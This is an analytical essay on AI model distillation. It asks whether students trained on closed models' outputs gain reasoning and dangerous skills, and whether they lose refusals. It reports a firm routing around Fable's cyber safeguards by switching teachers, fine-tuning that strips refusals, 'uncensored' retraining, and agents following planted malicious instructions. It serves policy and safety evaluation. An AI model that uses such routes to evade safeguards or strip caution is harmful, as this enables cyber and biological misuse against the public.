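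The main gains are too large to dismiss that way. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and nearly doubled its AIME 2024 score, to 50.0. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning raised the score further, to 56.7. The researchers presented this as a way to turn more computing time into better answers. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that the link between computing time and scores came largely from runs in which the researchers had cut the reasoning short, which lowered the scores. The 50.0 scored without adding "Wait" is the better measure of what the student learned from Gemini's traces.

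The choice of questions mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues discarded every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve, then favoured questions with long reasoning traces across 50 subject areas. When they picked 1,000 questions at random, the student reached only 36.7 on AIME 2024. When they picked for variety and ignored difficulty, it scored 26.7, no better than before training. Using all 59,000 questions gave 53.3, one problem more than the chosen 1,000, but took 394 hours of chip time instead of 7. The student improved even though only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the chosen 1,000 were correct.

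Changing the teacher had a large effect too. When R1's traces replaced Gemini's on the same 1,000 questions, the student's score on the 2025 contest rose from 26.7 to 50.0. That contest is a cleaner test because it took place after the team had chosen its questions. The new score matched that of DeepSeek's own student, which had trained on 800 times as many examples. Traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's, so a closed model isn't automatically the best teacher available.

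The size of a copying campaign is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges, the smallest total in Anthropic's September figures, were 400 times the thousand traces used to train s1. But s1's base model had not been trained to reason at length, and a company whose model already reasons well would gain less from the same traces.

These results are more consistent with the 2023 finding than they may seem. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining had already included a great deal of reasoning and that their examples merely activated it. Gudibande and colleagues said something similar about fine-tuning, though about a much weaker student. The pattern of gains also fits this explanation, since DeepSeek's student gained 13 points on GPQA, which requires specialist knowledge, and at least 31 on AIME, which requires little knowledge beyond school mathematics.

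### Distilling or learning by trial and error

A developer can also train reasoning without a teacher, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way from its V3 base model without worked examples. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9.

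DeepSeek then compared the two methods on a smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and found that distilling from R1 worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also highlights this result. Distillation probably did better because reinforcement learning can only reward good attempts that the model already makes occasionally. DeepSeek credits V3's success partly to the mathematics and code in its pretraining data, which let it produce plausible attempts from the start. A weaker model produces fewer such attempts, and a teacher's traces supply solutions it would rarely find on its own.

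Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every model they tried, although distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either alone. They note that the wider literature is split. Part of the disagreement may be due to the teacher. Theirs had at most 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, and a student has little to gain from a teacher only slightly ahead of it.

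If that is right, copying most helps companies with a modest base model or too little computing power for millions of attempts. DeepSeek had a strong base model in V3 and enough computing power for that many attempts.

### When a better teacher stops helping

One might expect a student to keep improving as its teacher does. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that it eventually gets worse. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained many pairs of teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. Each student learned to match its teacher's full probabilities. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better:

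$$L_S = L_T + g\,h$$

$$g = L_T^{-c_0}\big[1+(r/d_1)^{1/f_1}\big]^{-c_1f_1}, \qquad h = \big(A\,N_S^{-\alpha}+B\,D_S^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}$$

The symbols are these:

- $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's loss and the teacher's.
- $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text, and $r$ is the ratio $L_T/\widetilde{L}_S$.
- $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on.
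- $A$, $B$, $d_1$ and the letters in the exponents are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

The product $gh$ measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises the shortfall, because its predictions are harder to imitate. At first $L_T falls faster than the shortfall grows, so the student improves. Once the teacher is far enough ahead, the shortfall grows faster and the student gets worse. This change happens around $r = d_1$, so it depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have learned by itself. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on $L_T$. A larger student can make use of a better teacher.

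Busbridge and colleagues also found that, given enough text or computing power, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. Distillation is more efficient when the student's budget is limited and a teacher already exists. Someone buying answers through an API doesn't have to pay to train the teacher.

The formula's numbers don't apply directly to that buyer, who sees only text and usually fine-tunes a model that has finished pretraining. The s1 experiments show no sign that a stronger teacher hurt the student, since R1 scores higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and its traces produced the better student. A stronger teacher is also more likely to hurt a student that fits on a laptop than one like DeepSeek's V3, which has more than 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments behind the formula.

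### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

A newer comparison in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, points to a similar figure. The report uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, and lists Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 at 158. It puts the best American model at about 142 in January 2025, so American models gained about 21 points in the 17 months before Fable 5's release. At that rate, they would have passed 158 around February 2026, about five months before K3 came out.

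These figures depend on how one defines the lag. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at irregular intervals and that two models rarely have exactly the same score. Suppose an open model scores 158 in July, and closed models scored 155 in January and 160 in April. Counting from the weaker closed model gives a lag of six months, and counting from the stronger one gives three. Drawing a line between the two closed models' scores gives a little over four, so the same data can support any of the usual estimates.

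Copying would help explain why the lag is short despite a large gap in spending. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But a company that follows others has advantages besides access to their outputs. It knows which goals are achievable, it can reproduce published methods, as other groups did with R1's, and it can hire people who have used those methods.

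The timing isn't clear evidence of copying either. In SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's alleged copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, so much of it would have happened after the gap had narrowed and while it was widening again. Without copying, the gap might have widened more. SCSP, which regards distillation as a serious threat, says that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark scores can't distinguish a company's own progress from what it took from others.

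### How much of their standing comes from distillation

To measure how much skill a student gains from closed models' outputs, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with those outputs and once with whatever the developer would have used instead. No developer of a leading open-weight model is known to have published such a comparison.

How much a student gains from a closed model depends on what it would otherwise be trained on, and companies have other sources of training data. Beren, a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also prefers to distil from models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese companies could hire local experts to write examples of similar quality, but distil because it is far cheaper and less trouble. Companies could also use open-weight teachers. A Berkeley laboratory trained the reasoning model Sky-T1 on traces from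 Alibaba's open-weight QwQ for less than $450, according to Quanta Magazine. Sky-T1 scored 43.3 on AIME 2024, compared with s1's 50.0. Losing access to closed models might therefore add more to a company's development time and expenses than it takes away from its models' final ability.

Beren also says that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model its first examples before reinforcement learning, which produces "the real capabilities leaps". DeepSeek's own figures show why it is hard to divide the credit between the two. V3's base model scored 15.6 on AIME 2024, then 59.0 after training on a few thousand worked examples, and 74.0 after reinforcement learning. In that sequence, the examples added 43 points and reinforcement learning added 15. But R1-Zero reached 77.9 by reinforcement learning alone, which would suggest the examples added nothing on this test. Either method can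 produce much of the same gain, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the result. The examples may still have made the model more useful, because R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is sceptical that closed models add much during reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he responds to a claim that Chinese companies now use the strongest American models as teachers at that stage. He argues that using a model like Fable to grade millions of attempts would cost too much, and that this kind of grading is messy and wouldn't produce a large improvement. He accepts Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek and others have used Claude in this kind of pipeline, but says this doesn't establish a substantial effect. Anthropic's September report is consistent with his point about cost, since most of the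 traffic it describes went to the cheaper Opus models. The report is harder to reconcile with the idea that closed models hardly matter, because Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would be a lot of effort for a small gain.

Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, describes much of the daily work of improving models as finding ways to capture model-written data and produce more of it, but he questions how much depends on getting that data from the best American models.

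Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says that distillation "has become essential" to the rise of Chinese models. It cites Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, some of which discuss how to avoid detection. These papers are good evidence of interest and intent, but weaker evidence that any released model depended on distillation, since a company can study a technique without relying on it. "Distillation" in a technical report may also have nothing to do with closed models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers who train several specialised versions of their own model and distil them into one, or who use an earlier version as the teacher to restore abilities that later training had damaged.

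The White House took a middle position in its April 2026 memo, which said that unauthorised copies do not match the original's full performance but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. If so, the copies lag further behind than those benchmarks show. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, citing mainly the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A student that outdoes its teacher at some task must have got the extra ability elsewhere, perhaps from its own reinforcement learning or a second teacher. A provider that tested only its own model would then underestimate what the student could do.

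## Whether dangerous skills pass over when the teacher refuses to show them

A student that gets better at contest mathematics may take some business from the teacher's provider, but safety cases are about dangerous skills, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Providers filter answers about those subjects and could argue that the filters also make the skills harder to copy.

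The argument that filters also keep dangerous skills from student models rests on two premises. Filters keep dangerous answers from every customer, including one who is collecting training data, and a student can learn from its teacher only what the teacher's answers contain. So the student can't get the dangerous skill from those answers, however many its developer collects. If this is right, a provider that has shown its filters are good enough for ordinary customers has also shown that they keep dangerous skills from students.

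A provider needs this argument most when its model has the skill and only filters block access to it. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a company document, Fable 5 has the same weights but broader classifiers than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited users.

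### What gets past the filters

Anthropic designed its biology classifiers to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The classifiers let through a lot of expert work that could serve either medicine or weapons. In its September report, Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude in projects to design or redesign toxins, and says the classifiers hardly interfered, as intended. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. That request came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was one of the resellers that sell transcripts to AI developers.

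Filters can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated around 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic checked the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. There is also no sign that another developer obtained them. But the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. A provider that relies on its filters to keep dangerous material out of harvested data would have to show that they were running on all of its traffic.

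Even a small leak could supply a useful training set. If one in 10,000 of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba had contained good material on breaking into computers, that would be about 15,000 examples. s1 improved greatly at mathematics after training on only 1,000. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack, as ai.rud.is describes it, requires at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the student. The true share could be far lower than one in 10,000, but a low percentage alone would not rule out a useful training set.

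### A suppressed skill that the student did not learn

The rest of the argument assumes that the filters work. Its best experimental support comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). Unlearning stops a model from showing a skill, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the skill back. Lee and colleagues were trying to fix this weakness, and asked whether a new model trained on the first model's outputs would have the same hidden skill.

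Researchers built two small models, each with two skills that are easy to tell apart. A 100-million-parameter model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a 300-million-parameter model learned the four operations of arithmetic. The researchers then used three unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the first model and multiplication and division in the second. With one method, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87 percent to 1.3 percent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 87.5 to about 80 percent. The same method raised the language model's average loss on Korean text from 3.5 to around 12, close to what it would get by guessing at random among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

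Each suppressed model then served as the teacher for a randomly initialized student of the same design. The training text included the suppressed subjects, Korean and multiplication, but the teacher's predictions on them were nearly useless.

To test whether any of the skill remained, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the suppressed material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and used the result that was best for an attacker. The suppressed teachers recovered their skills quickly. Their students learned them much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The weakest result came from an unlearning method that left 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division and did more damage to addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student's resistance depends on how cleanly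 the suppressed skill is removed from the teacher's outputs while its other skills are preserved.

This is a demanding test, and it is the right one for open-weight models because anyone who downloads a student can fine-tune it on dangerous material. In these experiments, a skill that the teacher had but did not show mostly did not transfer to the student.

### Zhipu's attempt on Fable

In one reported case, filters got in the way of a real copying campaign. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-16006 and identifies it as Zhipu. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers used public lists of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. They wanted a leading American model to solve the challenges so they could train on the solutions.

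Zhipu's employees tried Fable 5 first. Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. The employees then switched to another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says they chose these two models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Javaheri and colleagues think most defences against distillation are likely to fail, but they make an exception for safeguards limited to one field and cite this case as a reported success. They think a provider can reasonably accept some loss of usefulness in cybersecurity in return for more protection.

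The case also suggests that harmless data is an imperfect substitute for examples of the dangerous skill. Zhipu was already collecting Claude's reasoning traces on a large scale, according to Anthropic, yet it still sought worked solutions to security problems, presumably because it expected to gain something from them that ordinary coding traces would not provide. That fits the 2023 finding that a small student improves most at a skill from training on examples of that skill.

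The safeguards protected Fable's answers but didn't stop the campaign. Another company supplied the solutions, and Anthropic doesn't say how good they were or how much GLM 5.3 gained from them. ai.rud.is describes GLM 5.3 as being as capable as Mythos 5, but offers no test results. If a student's developer can choose among several teachers, it can collect whatever the least protected teacher with the skill will provide. A provider can truthfully say that its own model was not the source, which helps its safety case but does little to protect the people the student might harm.

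### Students that already know something

Lee and colleagues' main result depends on students that start out knowing nothing, and another of their experiments shows how much. In that experiment, the teacher had never learned Korean, so its outputs could not contain any trace of the skill. The researchers trained two students to match this teacher, one that started from random weights and one that already knew both English and Korean. By the end, both students' predictions were almost identical to the teacher's on Korean text as well as English.

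The researchers then fine-tuned both students on Korean. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher did, while the one previously trained on Korean recovered it quickly. The same happened with arithmetic, which suggests that training on perfectly clean outputs had hidden the old skills without removing them.

A company that copies a closed model usually fine-tunes a model it has already pretrained on much of the public internet, including biology papers, code and descriptions of past cyberattacks. It can leave the teacher's refusals out of the fine-tuning data, so the student doesn't learn to imitate them. Fine-tuning on the teacher's harmless answers doesn't suppress whatever dangerous knowledge the student already had.

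Lee and colleagues also looked at students between these two extremes. Before distillation, they damaged the suppressed model's weights to a chosen degree:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the old weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model, and at $\alpha = 1$ nothing of that model is left. The more of the old weights the researchers discarded, the more slowly the skill came back. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 noticeably slowed the return of Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The teacher's refusal to show a skill made the skill harder to recover only to the extent that the researchers had first destroyed the student's existing knowledge, which a company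 trying to build the best model it can has no reason to do.

The paper's one test on dangerous subjects is of limited help here. It used Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological and cyber attacks. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and added no noise, so they only shrank every weight by a quarter. Their students resisted relearning better than models that had only undergone unlearning. But each student started as a slightly altered copy of its own teacher, while an outsider copying a closed model starts from different weights.

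| | Lee and colleagues' main experiments | A company copying a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the skill is blocked | In the teacher's weights | Partly or wholly by filters around an able teacher |
| Student's starting point | Random weights | A pretrained model |
| What the student trains on | The teacher's full probabilities | The teacher's text |
| How the skills relate | Largely separate, such as English and Korean | Overlapping, such as finding and exploiting software bugs |

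The filtered-data argument is also weak because harmless and dangerous skills overlap. A model that gets better at understanding unfamiliar code also gets better at finding flaws in it, whether to repair them or to exploit them. Planning a long task and recovering from mistakes along the way are also useful for both harmless and harmful work. Some skills overlap much less, as reading English teaches a model hardly any Korean, but a filter cannot withhold these shared abilities without making the model useless to honest customers.

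An experiment by Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues supports this objection. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) reports that open models can gain substantial dangerous capability from a well-protected model's answers, even when those answers are harmless. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a student learns only what its training data contains. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so the finding counted against their employer's safeguards. The experiment covers a single field, and the result may not hold to the same degree in others.

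### What Anthropic says it found

When Anthropic warned in February 2026 that copies would probably lack its safeguards, it assumed that dangerous capabilities would transfer. In September it said that they could transfer even through harmless data. According to its own research, a model distilled from a leading one "can help achieve dangerous capabilities", including in biology and cyber, even when the exchanges "contain little about those subjects". Anthropic explained that a student learns general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task.

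The report gives the finding and this explanation, but no experiment that a reader could check. It does not name the student, give any scores, or say how many exchanges the student was trained on. "Little" could mean a handful of examples or, in a collection of millions, many thousands. Anthropic also does not mention a comparison student trained on other data of similar quality, so readers can't tell whether the improvement came from Claude in particular or from additional training of any kind. "Can help achieve" would be true even of a very small gain.

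According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic's August risk report describes tests that may belong to the same research. The company fine-tuned base models on transcripts of real use and tested them on coding, cyber-offence and biology tasks. It repeated the experiment with defences that replace Claude's visible reasoning with shorter paraphrases. These clearly reduced the models' gains on coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed.

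If the defences reduced the gain in cyber-offence, real transcripts must have made the students better at attacking computers, and part of that improvement must have come from reasoning that the paraphrases blurred. This supports Anthropic's explanation. It is weaker evidence that harmless data was enough, because ordinary customers include security professionals, and it is unclear from the summary whether Anthropic removed their conversations first. The "mixed" result in biology is harder still to interpret. The students may have gained little to begin with, or their gains may have survived the paraphrasing, and these possibilities have opposite implications for a safety case.

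Filters may do more to stop a student model from learning biological skills than cyber skills, unless it already learned the relevant biology in pretraining. Much of cyber-offence consists of reasoning about code, and the student can check whether its attempts work. Biology depends more on specialised facts and laboratory experience. Students also seem to learn method better than facts from reasoning traces, since R1's students gained more in mathematics than in science.

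Anthropic has an interest in persuading governments that distillation is dangerous, so its unpublished findings deserve some caution. But this claim is also inconvenient for Anthropic because, if it is true, the company can't answer concerns about copies of Claude by pointing to how well its classifiers work.

### How to tell who is right

A matched comparison would distinguish between the two views. Researchers would train several copies of one pretrained model equally on the same kinds of question, changing only the source of the answers. They would then fine-tune every copy in the same way to remove refusals, so that refusal was not mistaken for inability, and test each copy on dangerous tasks under secure conditions.

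| Student's score | Source of the answers |
|---|---|
| $s_{\text{other}}$ | A permitted source of similar quality, such as an open-weight model with no known link to the closed one |
| $s_{\text{filtered}}$ | The closed model with its filters on |
| $s_{\text{open}}$ | The closed model with its filters off, which only the provider could supply |

The difference $s_{\text{filtered}} - s_{\text{other}}$ is what the closed model's permitted answers add to the student's dangerous skill. If the filtered-data argument is right, it should be close to zero on dangerous tasks, even if the student improves at mathematics and coding. Anthropic's claim implies a clear gain. The share of the possible gain that the filters prevent is

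$$\frac{s_{\text{open}} - s_{\text{filtered}}}{s_{\text{open}} - s_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose the three scores, in the order of the table, are 30, 45 and 50 (these numbers are invented). The closed model's answers could have added 20 points, and the filters prevented 5 of them, or a quarter. If the second score were 32 instead, the filters would have prevented 18 points, or nine-tenths. A provider could use a figure like this in a safety case to show how much its filters limit what the student learns, which it can't show by stating only that they block dangerous answers.

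Researchers would also want to check the filtered answers for dangerous material and repeat the test with that material removed, to see whether a gain came from leaks or from general reasoning. They could also use a different base model as the student, one whose developers had kept hazardous texts out of its pretraining data. If the gain then disappeared, the teacher's answers had mainly helped the original student use information from its pretraining. The provider could not dismiss such a gain, since the student would still have been less dangerous without the provider's model, but whoever pretrained the student would bear more of the responsibility.

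The comparison should continue past distillation. Javaheri and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published tests stop at distillation, although a capable company would go on to reinforcement learning. A small advantage after distillation might grow or vanish during that stage. Their own experiments covered only small models and mathematics, so they don't show which would happen with dangerous skills.

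Outsiders would struggle to run all of these tests, because providers forbid them to train competing models on their models' answers and would not switch off the filters for them. A provider has the transcripts and the unfiltered model, and it could publish the scores without releasing dangerous data. Anthropic has already tested the cyber-offence and biology skills of student models trained on its own transcripts, so it probably has some of these scores.

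## Whether refusals, hidden traits and weaknesses pass over

A student model can learn a dangerous skill without learning its teacher's caution. Filters, monitoring and bans are part of the provider's service, so training on the teacher's answers can't reproduce them. Refusals are text, so a student can learn them, but only if its developer includes them in the training data. A student may also pick up traits that no single answer reveals, or become vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as its teacher, without anyone intending it.

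### Refusals in the training data

When a closed model declines a request, it replies with a short message saying that it can't help. If a developer trains a student model on that exchange, the student becomes more likely to respond to similar requests with a similar message.

Gudibande and colleagues, whose students imitated ChatGPT's style without gaining its knowledge, found that the students also imitated its caution. They tested the students on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead language models to write something offensive, and scored the continuations automatically. The continuations became less toxic as the students trained on more ChatGPT conversations, which the researchers attributed to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT did. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the LLaMA models they started from had no refusal training, so the experiment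 could not show whether imitation weakens it. A student that avoids insults might also still explain how to make a poison.

Other developers soon removed the refusals from their training data. In a May 2023 post called *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford argued that many open models refused requests because their training data contained ChatGPT's refusals. He deleted the refusals from the ChatGPT-written data used to train WizardLM, an open model, and trained a new version on the rest.

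A company that copies a model's coding or mathematics skills may have few refusals to delete from its data, because harmless prompts rarely produce them. Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude concentrated on the skills a developer would most want to copy. If so, refusals probably made up little of the data, even before any filtering.

### Students trained only on harmless answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested what happens when the training data contain no requests to refuse. Their teacher was Meditron-7B, an open-weight medical model that they treated as if it were available only through an API. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12.

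They then tested both models and the original Llama-3 8B on 50 harmful medical requests they had written by hand. These ranged from forging prescriptions to weaponising a toxin. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers also used a language model to generate 5,000 more harmful requests.

| | Meditron-7B (teacher) | Llama-3 8B before training | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
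| Answered instead of refusing, 50 requests | 14% | 78% | 94% |
| Unsafe answers, 50 requests | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Unsafe answers, 5,000 requests | 48.9% | 47.7% | 65.3% |

The student was less cautious than either its teacher or the model it started from. More data didn't help. A student trained on 5,000 answers gave unsafe replies to 76 percent of the handwritten requests, compared with 86 percent for one trained on 10,000.

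The teacher's figures are hard to reconcile, however. Meditron could hardly have refused 86 percent of the requests and also given unsafe answers to 66 percent of them, unless Llama Guard labelled many refusals unsafe. The evidence that the student copied Meditron's medical skill is also weak, because the researchers measured how similar the two models' answers were. The student's answers were less similar to Meditron's than the untrained model's were by one measure, and slightly more similar by another.

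The study also lacks a student trained on medical answers from another source, so it can't show that distillation caused the loss of caution. Older work suggests that almost any fine-tuning might have caused it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. After training on the Alpaca examples, which an OpenAI model had written, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 16.1 percent of harmful requests, up from 0.3 percent. Training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers written by people, raised the rate by about as much, from 0.6 to 18.8 percent. The student therefore seems to lose its caution during any training that doesn't reinforce it, whoever wrote the answers.

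A test that counts only refusals can miss other harm. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge whether a question about demographic groups requires recognising a real difference between them. One question was whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly but harmlessly replied that hiring should depend on qualifications. After training on a teacher's explanations, it correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

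Across the test questions, distillation improved the student's judgements but made some of its explanations more harmful, even though the researchers had told the teacher not to repeat or elaborate on harmful content. To repair this, they first had to find the explanations that had got worse. They then had the teacher write safer ones and trained the student on those. This cut the number of worsened explanations by 72.6 percent and kept accuracy at 68.8 percent, compared with 39.0 percent before any training.

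### What R1's students lost

DeepSeek's six R1 distillations are a more realistic case, because people use them. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 models. They compared two of these distillations with models that another company, Deep Cogito, had built on the same base models. Deep Cogito used iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a model uses extra computation to produce better answers and is then trained on them.

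The most striking result is for adversarial robustness, which here means classifying sentences correctly after someone has altered their wording to mislead the model. With Qwen2.5-14B as the base, IDA improved the score, while R1's student scored 7.9 out of 100. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model scored 56.9 and R1's student scored 2.6, while IDA lowered the score by much less.

Deniz and colleagues attribute the problem to how R1's students were trained. They argue that a student trained only on its teacher's text, with no practice on its own, becomes too certain of the teacher's exact wording, so a small change to the input produces a very different output. To support this, they compared the models' internal responses to 50 altered sentences. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the R1 student of Llama scored 0.09 for similarity to the original, and the IDA model 0.83.

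That explanation can't be complete, since another of R1's students, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 on the same robustness tests. The collapse may also be partly an artefact of the test. The Llama student scored 10.0 on judging whether sentences in unusual styles were positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right. A score that low suggests that the student often gave no answer that could be scored. Deniz and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length can use those up before it gives an answer.

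The study's tests of harmful requests are more relevant to a safety case than its tests of altered sentences, because misreading a sentence is different from helping someone do harm. The Llama student scored 73.4 on harmful requests, against the original's 96.6, and 43.9 on resistance to jailbreaks, against 55.4. But the student probably never had the refusals it seems to have lost. DeepSeek built it from the raw pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the score of 96.6 almost certainly belongs to the version that Meta had trained to refuse. Anyone who starts from a raw model and copies only skills will get a similar result unless they add refusal training of their own.

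### Chinese models in government and academic tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The most secure of them, the May 2025 version of R1, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models CAISI tested. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Agents built on R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would find them.

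These figures don't establish why the models behave as they do. DeepSeek may have done less refusal training than its American competitors. To attribute the behavior to distillation, someone would need to compare R1 with a version that had the same safety training but no data from closed models, and nobody outside DeepSeek could build one.

Deniz and colleagues' scores make distillation look even less like the deciding factor. A higher score means a safer model on both measures:

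| Model | Developer | Resistance to jailbreaks | Response to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 99.5 | 85.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 90.2 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek | 51.8 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 51.4 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 49.7 | 90.0 |

On these tests R1 is almost indistinguishable from GPT-4o, a closed American model. CAISI used different jailbreaks and compared R1 with newer American models, so the two sets of results don't conflict. Qwen3.5-27B resisted jailbreaks better than any other model Deniz and colleagues list, although Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 on Claude's reasoning traces. If Anthropic is right, a model can be trained on a closed model's outputs and still be hard to jailbreak. Alibaba probably added that resistance itself, because reasoning traces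 about ordinary problems contain little that would teach a model to resist attacks.

### Passing safety on deliberately

Developers can use distillation to make a student model cautious. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to transfer the caution of SafeLM-1.7B, a small model, to more capable students. SafeLM's makers had built caution into its pretraining by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages as safer text and turning the worst ones into examples of refusal. Later fine-tuning did not easily erode this caution, but SafeLM was worse than an ordinary model at general tasks.

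They used on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on its own answers. The student receives a prompt on a sensitive subject and writes a reply. The teacher then reads the reply and, at each position, computes how probable it would have found every possible next token. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by lowering this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right]$$

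The symbols are these:

- $p_t(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $t$ of its own reply.
- $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for the same token after the same text.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the student's replies.

Suppose the student has begun to comply with a harmful request and gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that would continue the instructions, while the teacher gives it 0.01. That token alone adds about 2.5 to the loss, so training pushes the student strongly towards stopping. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text wouldn't cover this case, because a cautious teacher would never have written the first half of the answer. To save computation, Shang and colleagues included in the loss only the tokens to which the student gave the highest probabilities.

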